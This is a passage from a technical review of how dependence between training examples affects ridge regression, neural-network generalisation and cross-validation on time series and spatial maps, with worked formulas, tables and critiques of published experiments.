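With more parameters than examples, ridge regression gives the shortest weight vector that fits every example exactly as the penalty goes to zero. To see how dependence affects this solution when $\xi=100$, we can subtract 0.99 times the previous example from each example after the first, inputs and target alike. The same weight vectors fit the old and new examples, so the shortest one is unchanged. But the new inputs are independent over time and have 0.0198 times the original variance.

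If the noise is matched, the subtraction shrinks its variance by the same factor as the inputs' variance. Rescaling then gives an ordinary regression on independent examples, so the dependence doesn't affect the error. If the noise is independent, the subtraction raises its variance to $1.98\sigma^2$, and rescaling the inputs to their original variance brings the noise variance to $100\sigma^2$.

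In general, the noise term is that of independent data multiplied by $\frac1n\operatorname{Tr}(K^{-1}K')$. For independent noise this is the average diagonal entry of $K^{-1}$, which for exponential correlations is

$$\frac{1+\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}=\coth(1/\xi).$$

Correlation between inputs does not change the signal term. For example, take two parameters per example, uncorrelated variables with variance 1, a true weight vector of length 1 and $\sigma^2=0.25$. With independent examples, the excess risk is $0.5+0.25=0.75$. With correlated inputs and independent noise, it is $0.5+25=25.5$, whereas always predicting zero gives an excess risk of 1. Consecutive inputs are nearly identical but the noise in their targets is independent, so a model that fits both targets needs large weights.

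This seems to contradict the proofs that fresh noise is the benign case. But those concern limited classes after a burn-in, and the same formulas agree with them when there are few parameters. For exponential correlations, $p<n$ and no penalty, the noise term works out as

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\tilde\kappa}\ \text{ for independent noise,}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2(1+b\tilde\kappa)}{\tilde\kappa(b+\tilde\kappa)}\ \text{ for matched noise,}$$

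with $b=\coth(1/\xi)$ and $\tilde\kappa=\sqrt{b^2-1+(n/p)^2}-b$. The table gives its values at $\xi=100$ as multiples of $\sigma^2$. The last row assumes uncorrelated variables of equal variance.

| Parameters per example | Independent examples | Correlated inputs, independent noise | Correlated inputs, matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.71 |
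| 0.1 | 0.11 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 67 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |

With 1,000 examples per parameter, independent noise adds only 10% more error than it would with independent examples, while matched noise adds about 100 times as much as it would with independent examples. With two parameters per example, it is the other way round. Matched noise harms a small model because it persists along with the inputs and so looks like signal. The two kinds of noise add equal error at $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}/2$ parameters per example, or one parameter for every 14 examples here. At $\rho=0.8$, this is 0.3 parameters per example.

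### Double descent and the best penalty

As the number of parameters grows, the error of unpenalised least squares typically rises to a peak where $p=n$ and then falls, a pattern known as double descent. At the peak, only one set of weights fits the training data exactly, and those weights are often very large.

Atanasov and colleagues show that dependence softens the peak in error if the noise is matched and the penalty is nonzero. Near the peak, correlated inputs multiply the penalty by about $\coth(1/\xi)$. For uncorrelated variables with $p=n$, $\lambda=0.001$ and $\xi=100$, the effective ridge rises from 0.03 to 0.34. The noise term falls from $15\sigma^2$ to $1.4\sigma^2$, but the signal term rises from 0.016 to 0.15. With independent noise, the noise term is about $100\sigma^2$, so dependence makes the peak much higher. Without a penalty, the error at the peak is infinite in all these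 cases.

The best penalty removes most of the excess risk caused by independent noise. Moniri and Hassani (2024), in *Asymptotics of Linear Regression with Linearly Dependent Data*, find that this penalty does not depend on the correlations between samples. It is $\lambda=(p/n)\sigma^2/\|\bar w\|^2$ when the noise is independent and the true weights point in a random direction. In the example with two parameters per sample, the best penalty is 0.5, and it reduces the excess risk from 25.5 to 0.93. This is only slightly better than always predicting zero, and independent samples with the same penalty give 0.64. The hundredfold amplification therefore comes from exact fitting, but correlated inputs still carry less information about the weights when the noise is independent.

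Moniri and Hassani also report that dependence can move the peak. Without a penalty, the peak moves only if some inputs are exact linear combinations of others. If a data set contains every input twice, for instance, the peak comes at $p=n/2$. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that degenerate covariances and dependence can produce several peaks. One of its examples of dependence is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing data points.

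### Estimating the error from the training data

Generalised cross-validation (GCV) estimates the error on new data from a single fit. It divides the training error by $(1-D)^2$, where $D$ is the degrees of freedom per example, to correct for how closely the model has fitted the data. For independent examples, the estimate is exact in the same limit as the formulas above.

GCV can fail badly for dependent examples. With one parameter for every ten examples, no penalty, $\xi=100$ and matched noise, the training error is $0.049\sigma^2$ and the expected squared error on an independent example is $2.0\sigma^2$. GCV estimates the latter as $0.061\sigma^2$, which is 33 times too small. An older correction by Altman, designed for correlated noise but not correlated inputs, gives $20\sigma^2$, which is 10 times too large.

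Atanasov and colleagues derive the right factor for matched noise and call the result CorrGCV:

$$\text{error on new data}=\frac{\kappa}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Tr}K(K+\tilde\kappa)^{-1}}{\operatorname{Tr}K(K+\tilde\kappa)^{-1}-\operatorname{Tr}K^2(K+\tilde\kappa)^{-2}}\cdot\text{training error}.$$

Computing the factor requires $K$, but not the true weights, the noise level or $\Sigma$. One can estimate $K$ by fitting an exponential curve to the correlations or by measuring the correlation at each lag. The assumption of matched noise is harder to check because a flexible model absorbs much of the noise. If the noise is not matched, no such factor exists, because signal and noise contribute to the training error in different proportions than to the error on new data.

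*ROTI-GCV* (Luo, Li and Sur, 2024) solves the problem for independent noise. The method fits the model once for each of many penalties, and each fit's training error gives an equation in two unknowns, the signal strength and the noise variance. It solves these equations by least squares and inserts the solutions into an exact formula for the risk. It allows heavy-tailed inputs and many kinds of dependence between samples, but handles only simple correlations between features.

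In their test with $\rho=0.8$, 1,000 examples and 1,000 parameters, GCV and leave-one-out cross-validation gave error curves far from the true one, but the penalties they selected gave errors close to those from ROTI-GCV. Atanasov and colleagues found that only CorrGCV located the best penalty, but they used much stronger correlations and matched noise. So an estimate can be too inaccurate to measure a model's error and still be good enough for choosing a penalty, at least when dependence is moderate.

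### Testing soon after training

All these errors are for a test example independent of the training data. For a test example that is correlated with them, and matched noise, Atanasov and colleagues show that the expected error is the long-run error multiplied by

$$1-c+\tilde\kappa^2a^\top K(K+\tilde\kappa)^{-2}a,\qquad a=K^{-1}k,\quad c=k^\top K^{-1}k,$$

where $k$ lists the correlations between the test example and each training example. For exponential correlations and a test $\tau$ steps after training, $c=e^{-2\tau/\xi}$. At $\xi=100$ and $\tau=5$, $1-c=1-e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.095.

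If the model fits the training data exactly, the last term is zero and the measured error is about a tenth of the long-run error. The test input is 0.95 times the last training input plus a new part with 9.5% of the usual variance, and the noise has the same form. The model makes no error on the last training example, so only the new parts contribute to the measured error.

How far the measured error falls below the long-run error depends on how closely the model fits. Without a penalty, the measured error is 0.13 times the long-run error with ten examples per parameter, 0.46 times with 100 and 0.91 times with 1,000. For a rule fixed in advance there is no such gap, because its conditional risk averages out to its stationary risk.

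The low figure is right for a forecaster who retrains constantly and never predicts more than five steps ahead, but it is ten times too low as an estimate of accuracy next year. Bringing the discount below 1% for a model that fits its training data exactly requires a gap of 230 steps between training and test data, which is one reason to use blocked splits.

### Scaling laws and benign overfitting

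In many data sets, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ decay as a power of their rank, $k^{-\alpha}$, and the signal in direction $k$ contributes about $k^{-(2\alpha r+1)}$ to the variance of the target. With independent examples and a small enough penalty, the excess risk decays as $n^{-2\alpha\min(r,1)}$. Atanasov and colleagues show that this exponent stays the same when the correlations between examples decay exponentially or as a power of the time lag, even if the power-law decay is very slow.

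Their derivation sets the noise to zero, where the subtraction argument explains the result. If the targets are exact, a hundred nearly identical inputs determine as many weights as a hundred independent ones. With a penalty, dependence increases the error, but only by a bounded factor. Persistent noise can change the exponent at which the error falls with $n$. If the correlations of both inputs and noise fall like $k^{-0.3}$ with the lag $k$, the noise term for a fixed number of parameters falls like $n^{-0.6}$ instead of $n^{-1}$.

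In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy data exactly, yet its excess risk tends to zero. This requires far more parameters than examples and a $\Sigma$ with very many weak directions, over which the fitted noise spreads so thinly that it hardly affects predictions. In *Benign Overfitting in Time Series Linear Model with Over-Parameterization*, Nakakita and Imaizumi (2022) prove that this can also happen with time series. If all features have the same correlations over time, their bound on the signal term is the same as for independent data. Their bound on the noise term contains the largest eigenvalue of $K^{-1}K'$, where the bound for independent data has only $\sigma^2$. If the noise is matched, this eigenvalue is 1, and they describe the effect as implicit decorrelation.

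For independent noise and $\xi=100$, the eigenvalue is 200, twice the average from the exact calculation. Their lower bound contains the factor 1/200, so the upper and lower bounds differ here by a factor of at least 40,000, even though they describe the bounds as tight up to constants. The exact result is close to the upper bound.

The error still tends to zero when multiplied by a fixed factor of 100, but the factor can matter greatly in practice. In one of their examples, where the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ fall only slightly faster than $1/k$, the noise term shrinks roughly like $1/\log n$. Offsetting the factor of 100 then takes $n^{100}$ examples instead of $n$.

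### How far this applies to trained networks

If the weights of a very wide network barely move from their random initial values, as in the gradient-descent proof described earlier, the network behaves like ridge or least-squares regression on fixed features. Theorists call this the lazy regime. The formulas could describe such a network if its features satisfied the model's assumptions.

The Gaussian assumption is probably the least serious obstacle. For independent noise, Moniri and Hassani prove that inputs built linearly from independent, light-tailed non-Gaussian variables give the same limiting error as Gaussian inputs with the same correlations. The result covers features that follow the series of halved coin tosses, even though that series is not alpha-mixing.

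The assumption that all features have the same correlations over time is more restrictive. Even if the raw inputs satisfy it, a network's features usually do not. For example, if a Gaussian input has correlation $\rho^k$ at lag $k$, its square has correlation $\rho^{2k}$, which decays twice as fast. No single subtraction can then make all features independent over time.

Lahiry and Tieplova (2026), in *Inference in High-Dimensional Time Series Regression Models*, take a step towards this case. They derive the exact error of the ridge weights when groups of features follow AR(1) processes with different coefficients and the noise is independent. They assume that the coefficients are known and that different features are independent, though a network's features rarely are. For features with different correlations, Nakakita and Imaizumi give only bounds, and dependence affects the signal term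 in these bounds too. Short memory doesn't change the bounds' rate of convergence, but long memory can slow it.

The model describes networks that learn their features less closely, because those features depend on the same noisy targets as the final weights. No formula here gives their error. From the subtraction argument, we might still expect problems where inputs are nearly identical, since any model that fits their independently noisy targets must change steeply between them. Early stopping or a penalty can prevent this by leaving some of the noise unfitted.

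## Experiments on simulated series

No formula gives the error of a network that learns its own features from dependent data, but experimenters can measure it in simulations. They choose how strongly the observations depend on each other, and they know the true regression function, so they can calculate excess risk directly. Keeping everything else fixed is hard, because changing the dependence of a series usually changes its other properties too.

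### A comparison at equal length

Ma and Safikhani used a simulation to look for the cost of dependence that appears in their theorem as an extra factor of $(\log n)^4$. They generated targets from four inputs,

$$Y_t=2\sum_{i=1}^4\cos(X_{t,i})+\eta_t,$$

where the $\eta_t$ are independent standard normal noise. The inputs followed an autoregression with coefficient $\rho=0.2$ or $0.6$. For comparison, they drew independent inputs with the same distribution at each time. The sample size ranged from 100 to 6,400. A small network trained on the first half of each sample and stopped at its lowest error on the next quarter. The last quarter then measured its squared distance from the true function. Over 200 repetitions, the errors for dependent and independent data were similar, and Ma and Safikhani suggest that the extra logarithms may be an artefact of the proof.

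If the $(\log n)^4$ factor were real, it should have been visible, because it grows about eighteenfold as the training half grows from 50 to 3,200 observations. The errors for dependent data would then have decreased much more slowly than those for independent data.

But the dependence in this experiment is very weak. Each of the first three inputs is $\rho$ times the *next* input's previous value plus new noise, and the fourth is pure noise. A disturbance therefore moves from the fourth input to the first and disappears after three steps. Each input on its own is a series of independent values, and input vectors four or more steps apart are exactly independent. A proof for this process could split the series into four interleaved independent samples, which would weaken the bound by a constant factor but add no logarithmic factors. Even at $\rho=0.6$, 6,400 observations estimate the average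 of $f_0(X_t)$ about as precisely as 4,200 independent ones. The noise is also fresh, so from the theorems of Ziemann and Tu we would expect little difference in any case. The experiment confirms that weak dependence in the inputs does little harm when the noise is fresh, but it does not test dependence that lasts for hundreds of steps.

Ma and Safikhani also fitted networks to four autoregressions, without a comparison on independent data. Least squares converged faster than the network on the two linear autoregressions, while the network did better on the two nonlinear ones. An LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step, performed about as well as the feed-forward network on all four.

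Ma and Safikhani's one test on real data forecasts monthly inflation from February 2002 to late 2011. With four past values of inflation as inputs, a three-layer network had a mean squared error of 15.71, compared with 18.05 for linear regression and 17.44 for a six-layer network. These are squared percentage points at an annual rate, so the typical errors of the three-layer network and linear regression are about 4.0 and 4.2 points. With about 118 forecasts, a single miss of 17 points would be enough to produce a difference this large. When Ma and Safikhani added selected economic indicators to the inputs, linear regression had the lowest error of all, 15.42, but its error rose to 172 with slightly more indicators. The test shows that a network can compete with linear regression on a short dependent series, but it cannot show how much the dependence increased the error.

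### A comparison at equal effective sample size

Gahtan and Bronstein varied dependence much more. They trained temporal convolutional networks, the class covered by their theorem, to forecast the next value of an AR(1) series from the previous 32. Their 288 runs combine four values of $\rho$ from 0.2 to 0.8, six effective sample sizes from 500 to 16,000, four depths from two to eight layers, and three random seeds. They argue that comparing series of equal length is unfair because strongly dependent series contain less information. So they chose each length to keep the effective sample size for estimating the mean the same for every $\rho$.

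At an effective sample size of 2,000, the average gap between test and training error was 0.018 for $\rho=0.8$ and 0.074 for $\rho=0.2$. The paper concludes that stronger dependence can improve generalisation when the amount of information is held equal, perhaps because convolutional networks exploit regularities in time.

A simpler explanation is the matching itself. The table compares the two settings. The lengths, noise level and gaps come from Gahtan and Bronstein, and the other rows follow from their set-up.

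| At an effective sample size of 2,000 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the series | 3,000 | 18,000 |
| Training windows | 2,368 | 14,368 |
| Test windows | 568 | 3,568 |
| Training steps per pass through the data | 37 | 225 |
| Variance of the noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of the variance that a forecaster can predict | 4% | 64% |
| Mean gap (standard deviation) | 0.074 (0.081) | 0.018 (0.036) |

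The strongly dependent series is six times as long, so it contains six times as many independent noise terms. The error of a least-squares next-step forecast depends on the raw length $N$, not on the effective sample size for the mean. With $k$ coefficients and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the training error is about $k\sigma^2/N$ below $\sigma^2$ and the true error is about the same amount above it, so the gap is about $2k\sigma^2/N$ for any $\rho$.

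If the networks behaved similarly, making the series six times longer would reduce the gap from 0.074 to about 0.012 without any benefit from dependence. Gahtan and Bronstein's fitted curve for $\rho=0.2$, which falls like $N_{\text{eff}}^{-1.21}$, implies a gap of about 0.0085 at 18,000 observations. The measured gap at $\rho=0.8$ is larger than both figures, but its standard error is 0.010, so the difference could be due to chance. At equal length, these results provide no evidence that dependence helps.

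The fitted rates range from about $N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.9}$ to $N_{\text{eff}}^{-1.2}$. Gahtan and Bronstein contrast them with the $N^{-1/2}$ rate of worst-case bounds, but $1/N$ is the ordinary rate for least squares with a fixed number of coefficients, so the faster rates need no special explanation either.

Changing the sign of $\rho$ shows the problem with matching. If $z_t$ is an AR(1) series with coefficient 0.8, then $(-1)^tz_t$ is an AR(1) series with coefficient −0.8. The two forecasting problems are equally hard for a linear forecaster without a constant term, because alternating the signs of the weights turns one into the other. But an effective sample size of 2,000 corresponds to 18,000 values of the first series and only 222 of the second. Matching on effective sample size would therefore make positive dependence seem to help a great deal.

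### Other weaknesses of the experiment

The statistical evidence is weaker than Gahtan and Bronstein state. They report $p<0.001$ from a Welch test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances, and an effect size of about 1.5 standard deviations. Their published means and standard deviations, with 12 runs in each group, give

$$t=\frac{0.074-0.018}{\sqrt{(0.081^2+0.036^2)/12}}\approx2.2,$$

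so $p$ is about 0.045 and the effect size about 0.9. Even this treats the 12 runs as independent repetitions of one experiment, when they are three seeds at each of four depths. A 95% interval for the mean gap at $\rho=0.8$, calculated the same way, runs from −0.005 to 0.041 and therefore includes zero.

Some of the variation comes from the test sets. Even a forecaster that used the true rule, and so did not overfit, would show a random gap with a standard deviation of about 0.017 at $\rho=0.2$ and 0.007 at $\rho=0.8$.

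Gahtan and Bronstein also used the loss on the test data to decide when to stop training. Because the same data were used to choose the network and to evaluate it, the test loss tends to be too low. Ma and Safikhani avoided this by using a separate quarter of the data to decide when to stop. Gahtan and Bronstein's rule may also affect the two settings differently, because it stops training after 20 passes without improvement, which is about 740 training steps at $\rho=0.2$ and 4,500 at $\rho=0.8$.

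The gap is also an odd measure to rely on when the best achievable error is known to be 0.25. At $\rho=0.2$, always forecasting zero has an error of 0.260, so a perfect forecaster improves on it by only 0.010. In least squares, half the gap comes from training error below the best achievable error and half from true error above it. If the same split held here, the gap of 0.074 would imply a true error of about 0.287 for the network, which is worse than always forecasting zero. Reporting the excess risk, which is the true error minus 0.25, would have shown whether the network was in fact worse.

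A separate grid of 960 runs used fixed raw lengths, with ten seeds per setting. It would allow the comparison that the matched runs do not, but Gahtan and Bronstein do not report its gaps for each level of dependence.

They fit the gap in the 288 matched runs as a constant plus a multiple of the main term in their bound. The fitted constant is 2.57 and the multiple is positive, so every fitted gap is above 2.57, but the gaps in the table average less than 0.1. The fit must use a different scale or contain a mistake, and it is not evidence that the gaps follow the form of the bound.

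Gahtan and Bronstein repeated the experiment on electrocardiograms. The gap fell roughly as $N^{-0.79}$, where $N$ is the length of the record, and grew about in proportion to the depth, whereas their bound grows with the square root of the depth. They could not control the dependence in these signals, so the results only illustrate how gaps behave on real data. The test segment comes from the same recording as the training segment, so the results do not carry over to new patients.

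### Other controlled experiments

Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws*, report a different pattern from both earlier experiments. They simulated AR(1) data to accompany a theory of kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear form of ridge regression. For series of equal length, the error was larger at $\rho=0.8$ than under weaker dependence, though it fell at a similar rate. The error curves nearly coincided when plotted against the effective sample size.

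The persistence of the noise could explain why the experiments disagree. With fresh noise at each step and a small model, series of the same length should give about the same error, even if their dependence differs. If the noise persists as long as the inputs, the exact formulas for ridge regression show that errors can be closer when the series have the same effective sample size instead. Bi and Calhoun's theorem replaces $n$ with the effective sample size for every kind of noise, which cannot be right for next-step forecasts.

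Recent work on other architectures also varies dependence, but mostly to answer different questions. *Immediate Derivatives Suffice for Online Recurrent Adaptation* (2026) feeds AR(1) inputs to a simple recurrent network and to RetNet, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. It uses five values of $\rho$ from 0 to 0.99, with ten seeds each, and scales the noise so that the inputs always have variance 1. This is a better design than keeping the noise constant, but the paper measures the alignment between two parts of the training gradient rather than the error on new data.

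Even when the variance is held fixed, the difficulty of the task changes with $\rho$. The networks in that experiment have to reproduce the input from 50 steps earlier. The current input explains almost none of that earlier input's variance at $\rho=0.9$ but 37% of it at $\rho=0.99$, so a network needs less memory at the higher value. *An Uncertainty Principle for Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) proves that linear recurrent networks, which are the core of many state-space models, cannot copy a distant input exactly if they have too few memory units, and that the lower bound on their error shrinks as $\rho$ approaches 1. This happens even with unlimited data, so a lower error at high $\rho$ need not mean better generalisation.

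The same confusion can arise with transformers. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues, 2026) studies sequences that a hidden Markov chain generates through a noisy channel. Its bound on the error from using only the last $M$ tokens falls exponentially with $M$, and faster when the source forgets its past quickly. A source that forgets slowly may therefore need a longer context. If an experimenter varied the rate of forgetting but kept the context length fixed, the error could change because of the missing context instead of dependence among the training examples.

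*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) proves a bound on the expected generalisation gap that grows with both the mixing time and the context length. Its experiments vary only the context length, so they do not test the bound's dependence on mixing time. On a collection of short stories and on hourly readings from an electrical transformer, longer contexts lowered both training and test loss but widened the gap between them, which again shows that a wider gap can accompany better predictions. On the hourly data, history beyond about 24 hours brought no statistically supported improvement.

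### A design that separates the effects

To vary dependence without changing the difficulty of the task, an experimenter can generate inputs and noise separately:

$$Y_t=f_0(X_t)+e_t.$$

Here $X_t$ is an AR(1) series with variance 1 and coefficient $\rho_x$, and $e_t$ is an independent AR(1) series with variance $\sigma^2$ and coefficient $\rho_e$. The distribution of a single pair $(X_t,Y_t)$ is the same for all values of the two coefficients. For a network that sees only $X_t$, the best forecast and its error therefore stay the same too. (A network that also saw past targets could predict part of the persistent noise.)

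For a linear rule $a+bx$, one can calculate the expected results in advance. In a long series, errors in the constant and the slope add the following amounts to the excess risk, in units of $\sigma^2/N$:

| Inputs, ρₓ | Noise, ρₑ | From the constant | From the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 4.6 |

The constant depends only on $\rho_e$, through $(1+\rho_e)/(1-\rho_e)$. The slope follows the same formula with $\rho_x\rho_e$ in place of $\rho_e$, so persistence affects the slope only if both the inputs and the noise are persistent. Training a deep network on all four combinations of persistent or independent inputs and noise would show whether it follows the same pattern.

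Each combination needs several raw lengths, with a separate series for deciding when to stop training and a long independent one for measuring excess risk against $f_0$. It also needs many more repetitions. With the spread that Gahtan and Bronstein observed at $\rho=0.2$, it would take about 120 independent runs to bring the standard error of the gap down to 10% of its mean. One could then estimate the effective sample size from the learning curves. If 18,000 dependent examples gave the same excess risk as 4,000 independent ones, their effective sample size would be 4,000 for that network and task.

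The order of training examples is another variable, because consecutive examples in a training step resemble each other even if the full data set is large and varied. *I Have a Stream* (2026), a study of learning from continuous video, shows how to separate order from content. One baseline draws frames at random from the same video as the streaming runs, for the same number of training steps. Another shuffles a collection of unrelated photographs once and presents them as a fixed stream with overlapping batches. However, the random-order baselines use a different learning-rate schedule from the streaming runs, so order is not the only difference.

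## Held-out tests on real maps and series

Nobody knows the true regression function for real data, so researchers have to test the model on examples held back from training. They usually choose these examples at random. Cross-validation repeats the test by dividing the data into parts, called folds, and testing a model on each fold after training it on the others.

A random split is valid for independent examples, but when examples are dependent, it leaves near-copies of the test examples in the training set. If a random fifth of an hourly temperature record serves as test data, 96% of the test hours have a training hour directly before or after them. A model can then score well by interpolating between neighbours, even if it would be useless for predicting temperatures next year or at a distant station.

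The choice of test set affects a model's score but doesn't change the trained model. Comparisons of random and blocked splits therefore mainly provide evidence about error estimates, and only indirect evidence about how dependence affects training.

### Testing near the training data and far from it

The best-known case is a map of forest biomass in central Africa. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used inventories of 11.8 million trees to calculate the biomass in thousands of one-kilometre pixels. They then predicted that biomass from nine satellite measurements and 27 environmental variables. Their model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, so the study does not test deep networks.

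With random ten-fold cross-validation, the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass ($R^2$) was 0.53, and the typical error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare. Holding out whole clusters of pixels up to 150 km across lowered $R^2$ to 0.14 and raised the error to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. Predicting the average everywhere gave an error of 82 tonnes per hectare.

Neighbouring clusters still touch, so Ploton and colleagues also held out single pixels and removed all training pixels within a chosen distance of each one. $R^2$ was 0.50 without this buffer, about 0.15 with a buffer of 50 km, and practically zero beyond 100 km, which is close to the 120 km over which biomass itself is correlated.

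A second random forest, given only each pixel's coordinates, did about as well at every distance. The satellite and environmental variables also predicted a pixel's coordinates to within about 25 km, so the first model probably used them mostly to infer location. The standard check for this problem is to look for spatial correlation in the model's errors. It found none after random cross-validation because the model had already fitted the spatial pattern.

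In the buffered test, Ploton and colleagues discarded test pixels whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data, so removing a region and its climate did not force the model to extrapolate beyond that range. New combinations of familiar values could still make the task harder, but they would not explain why coordinates alone worked equally well.

Kattenborn, Schiefer and colleagues (2022), in *Spatially autocorrelated training and validation samples inflate performance assessment*, trained a U-net, a convolutional network that labels every pixel of an image, to identify tree species in drone photographs. They photographed 47 sites in the Black Forest, each 100 metres square, and cut the images into tiles about 2.5 metres wide. They trained the network on 80% of the tiles from 10, 25 or 40 sites, then tested each trained network both on the remaining tiles from those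 sites and on tiles from seven other sites.

Testing on tiles from familiar sites overstated the network's F1 score by 27.9% with 10 training sites, 17.7% with 25 and 14.6% with 40. The F1 score combines the share of a species' pixels that the network finds with the share of pixels it assigns to that species that are correct. The same network was used in both tests, so differences in training cannot explain the gap. Randomly altering the training images, a common remedy for overfitting, did not significantly reduce the gap.

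Tiles less than 20 metres apart were the most alike, and some probably showed the same tree. But even distant tiles from one photograph resembled each other more than tiles from different photographs, perhaps because they shared light and season. A 20-metre buffer would therefore not have been enough to imitate a new site.

Both studies treat the blocked score as more realistic. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) has firmer grounds for this because it compares the cross-validation estimates with tests on later data. Random splits overstated the AUC by up to 0.16 for a plant and a migratory fish. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random place with the species above one without it. Blocks as wide as the range of spatial correlation removed most of this bias.

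### Whether rankings change

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a random split raises every model's score by the same amount, in which case the best model would still score highest. It used Salinas, a standard image of farmland that records 204 wavelengths for each pixel. Models assign each pixel to one of 16 types of land cover. In a random split with about 8% of the labelled pixels in the training set, 47.69% of the test pixels touched a training pixel. The alternative split used separate stretches of land with a buffer between them.

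Many models classify a pixel using the patch around it, so the parts of the split must be farther apart. Two patches that extend $r$ pixels in each direction from their centres overlap unless the centres are at least $2r+1$ pixels apart. Faghih and colleagues limited all models to patches of 5 by 5 pixels and removed every pixel whose patch reached into the buffer or another part of the split.

They gave ten models the same number of tuning runs and averaged the results over five random seeds. With training sets of equal size, the mean F1 score over classes fell from 0.926 under the random split to 0.779. The table shows how the ranking changed. (The random-split ranks come from the larger training set that is usual for this benchmark.)

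| Model | Rank, random split | Rank, separated split | Loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt2D | 1 | 1 | 0.136 |
| S²Mamba | 2 | 2 | 0.132 |
| SpectralFormer | 3 | 8 | 0.223 |
| Support vector machine | 4 | 4 | 0.147 |
| ResNet1D | 5 | 3 | 0.109 |
| Random forest | 6 | 5 | 0.151 |
| CNN1D | 7 | 6 | 0.126 |
| HybridSN | 8 | 9 | 0.228 |
| SS3FCN | 9 | 7 | 0.148 |
| PLS-DA | 10 | 10 | 0.074 |

The top two places and the last place did not change, but SpectralFormer, a transformer, fell from third to eighth, behind a support vector machine and a random forest. The comparison used only one image and one split of it. The two leading models normally read patches of 15 by 15 and 11 by 11 pixels, so their results here are for restricted versions.

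Part of the average loss may have a cause other than near-copies. The separated split uses as many training pixels as the random split, but takes them from a few stretches of the image instead of the whole image, so they resemble each other more and contain less information. A model trained on them should therefore do worse on any test. Kattenborn and colleagues avoided this problem by testing one network twice.

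Separated splits also limit which models one can test. HyperSIGMA, a large pretrained model, needs 16 pixels on each side, but no training pixel in this split has more than 12 clear pixels around it. A short time series sets a similar limit for a network with a long input window.

A misleading score can harm the final model when researchers use it to choose inputs, settings or architectures. Dependence can also harm the model during training. *Limitations of machine learning in a spatial context* shows that if the inputs reveal the location, a flexible model can fit spatially correlated noise and learn a distorted relation between inputs and target. It then predicts less well where the spatial pattern is different. The exact formulas for ridge regression included a simple case of this, in which noise that persisted along with the inputs looked like signal.

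### The dispute over blocked splits

Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, recommend blocked splits wherever the data are dependent, even if the model's errors show no correlation. In their simulations, blocked estimates were higher and closer to the true error. They warn that because environmental conditions change across a map, a block can take a whole range of conditions out of the training data, and the test then overestimates the error of interpolation.

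Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) made this their main objection in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they knew the prediction error at every location. For each of three sampling designs, they drew 500 sample locations, trained a random forest and estimated its error in several ways, repeating the whole procedure 500 times.

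Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the sample locations were evenly or randomly spread, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. The two blocked methods overestimated the error under all three designs, and the version with a 350 km buffer did so severely.

Wadoux and colleagues instead recommend measuring the mapped quantity at new locations chosen at random from the whole mapped area. Once a map is finished, its error at each location is fixed, so the average error over random locations is an unbiased estimate of the average over the map. The estimate is unbiased however strongly neighbouring errors resemble each other, just as a random opinion poll is unbiased in a country where neighbours vote alike. The method is often impractical, though, because many data sets combine whatever measurements were available.

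Rolf (2023) argues in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* that both sides can be right because one estimates the accuracy of a particular map and the other estimates how well a model will do outside the sampled region. Wadoux and colleagues complain that nobody has defined what it means to validate a model rather than a map. The distinction between conditional and stationary risk offers a definition, in which validating a map measures accuracy on the landscape that produced the training data, while validating a model measures accuracy on an independent landscape.

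### A road on which each method is right

Suppose a surveyor maps soil moisture along a 1,000 km road divided into one-kilometre cells. The values have mean 0 and variance 1, and cells $k$ km apart have correlation $0.8^k$. The surveyor measures each cell with probability one half and predicts each unmeasured cell as $0.8^k$ times the value of the nearest measured cell, $k$ km away.

The expected squared error at distance $k$ is $1-0.64^k$. The nearest measured cell is $k$ km away with probability $0.75\times0.25^{k-1}$, so the average error over the unmeasured cells is

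$$1-\sum_{k\ge1}0.75\times0.25^{k-1}\times0.64^k\approx0.43.$$

Holding out one measured cell at a time gives the same error of 0.43, because the other measured cells are arranged around a held-out cell exactly as they are around an unmeasured one. Also removing all measurements within 20 km gives an error of 1.00, because the prediction is then practically zero everywhere. This is the correct error for predictions on a distant road with the same statistics.

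| Cells to predict | True error | Random split | Split with 20 km buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps on the measured road | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| A distant road | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Equal numbers of both | 0.71 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

Neither split is right in the last row, and most real maps resemble that row. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) therefore proposes matching the split to the intended use. One such method measures how far each location on the map is from its nearest sample, then chooses folds so that the distances between held-out points and training points have a similar distribution. On the road, half of the held-out cells would be near measured cells and half would not, which gives 0.71.

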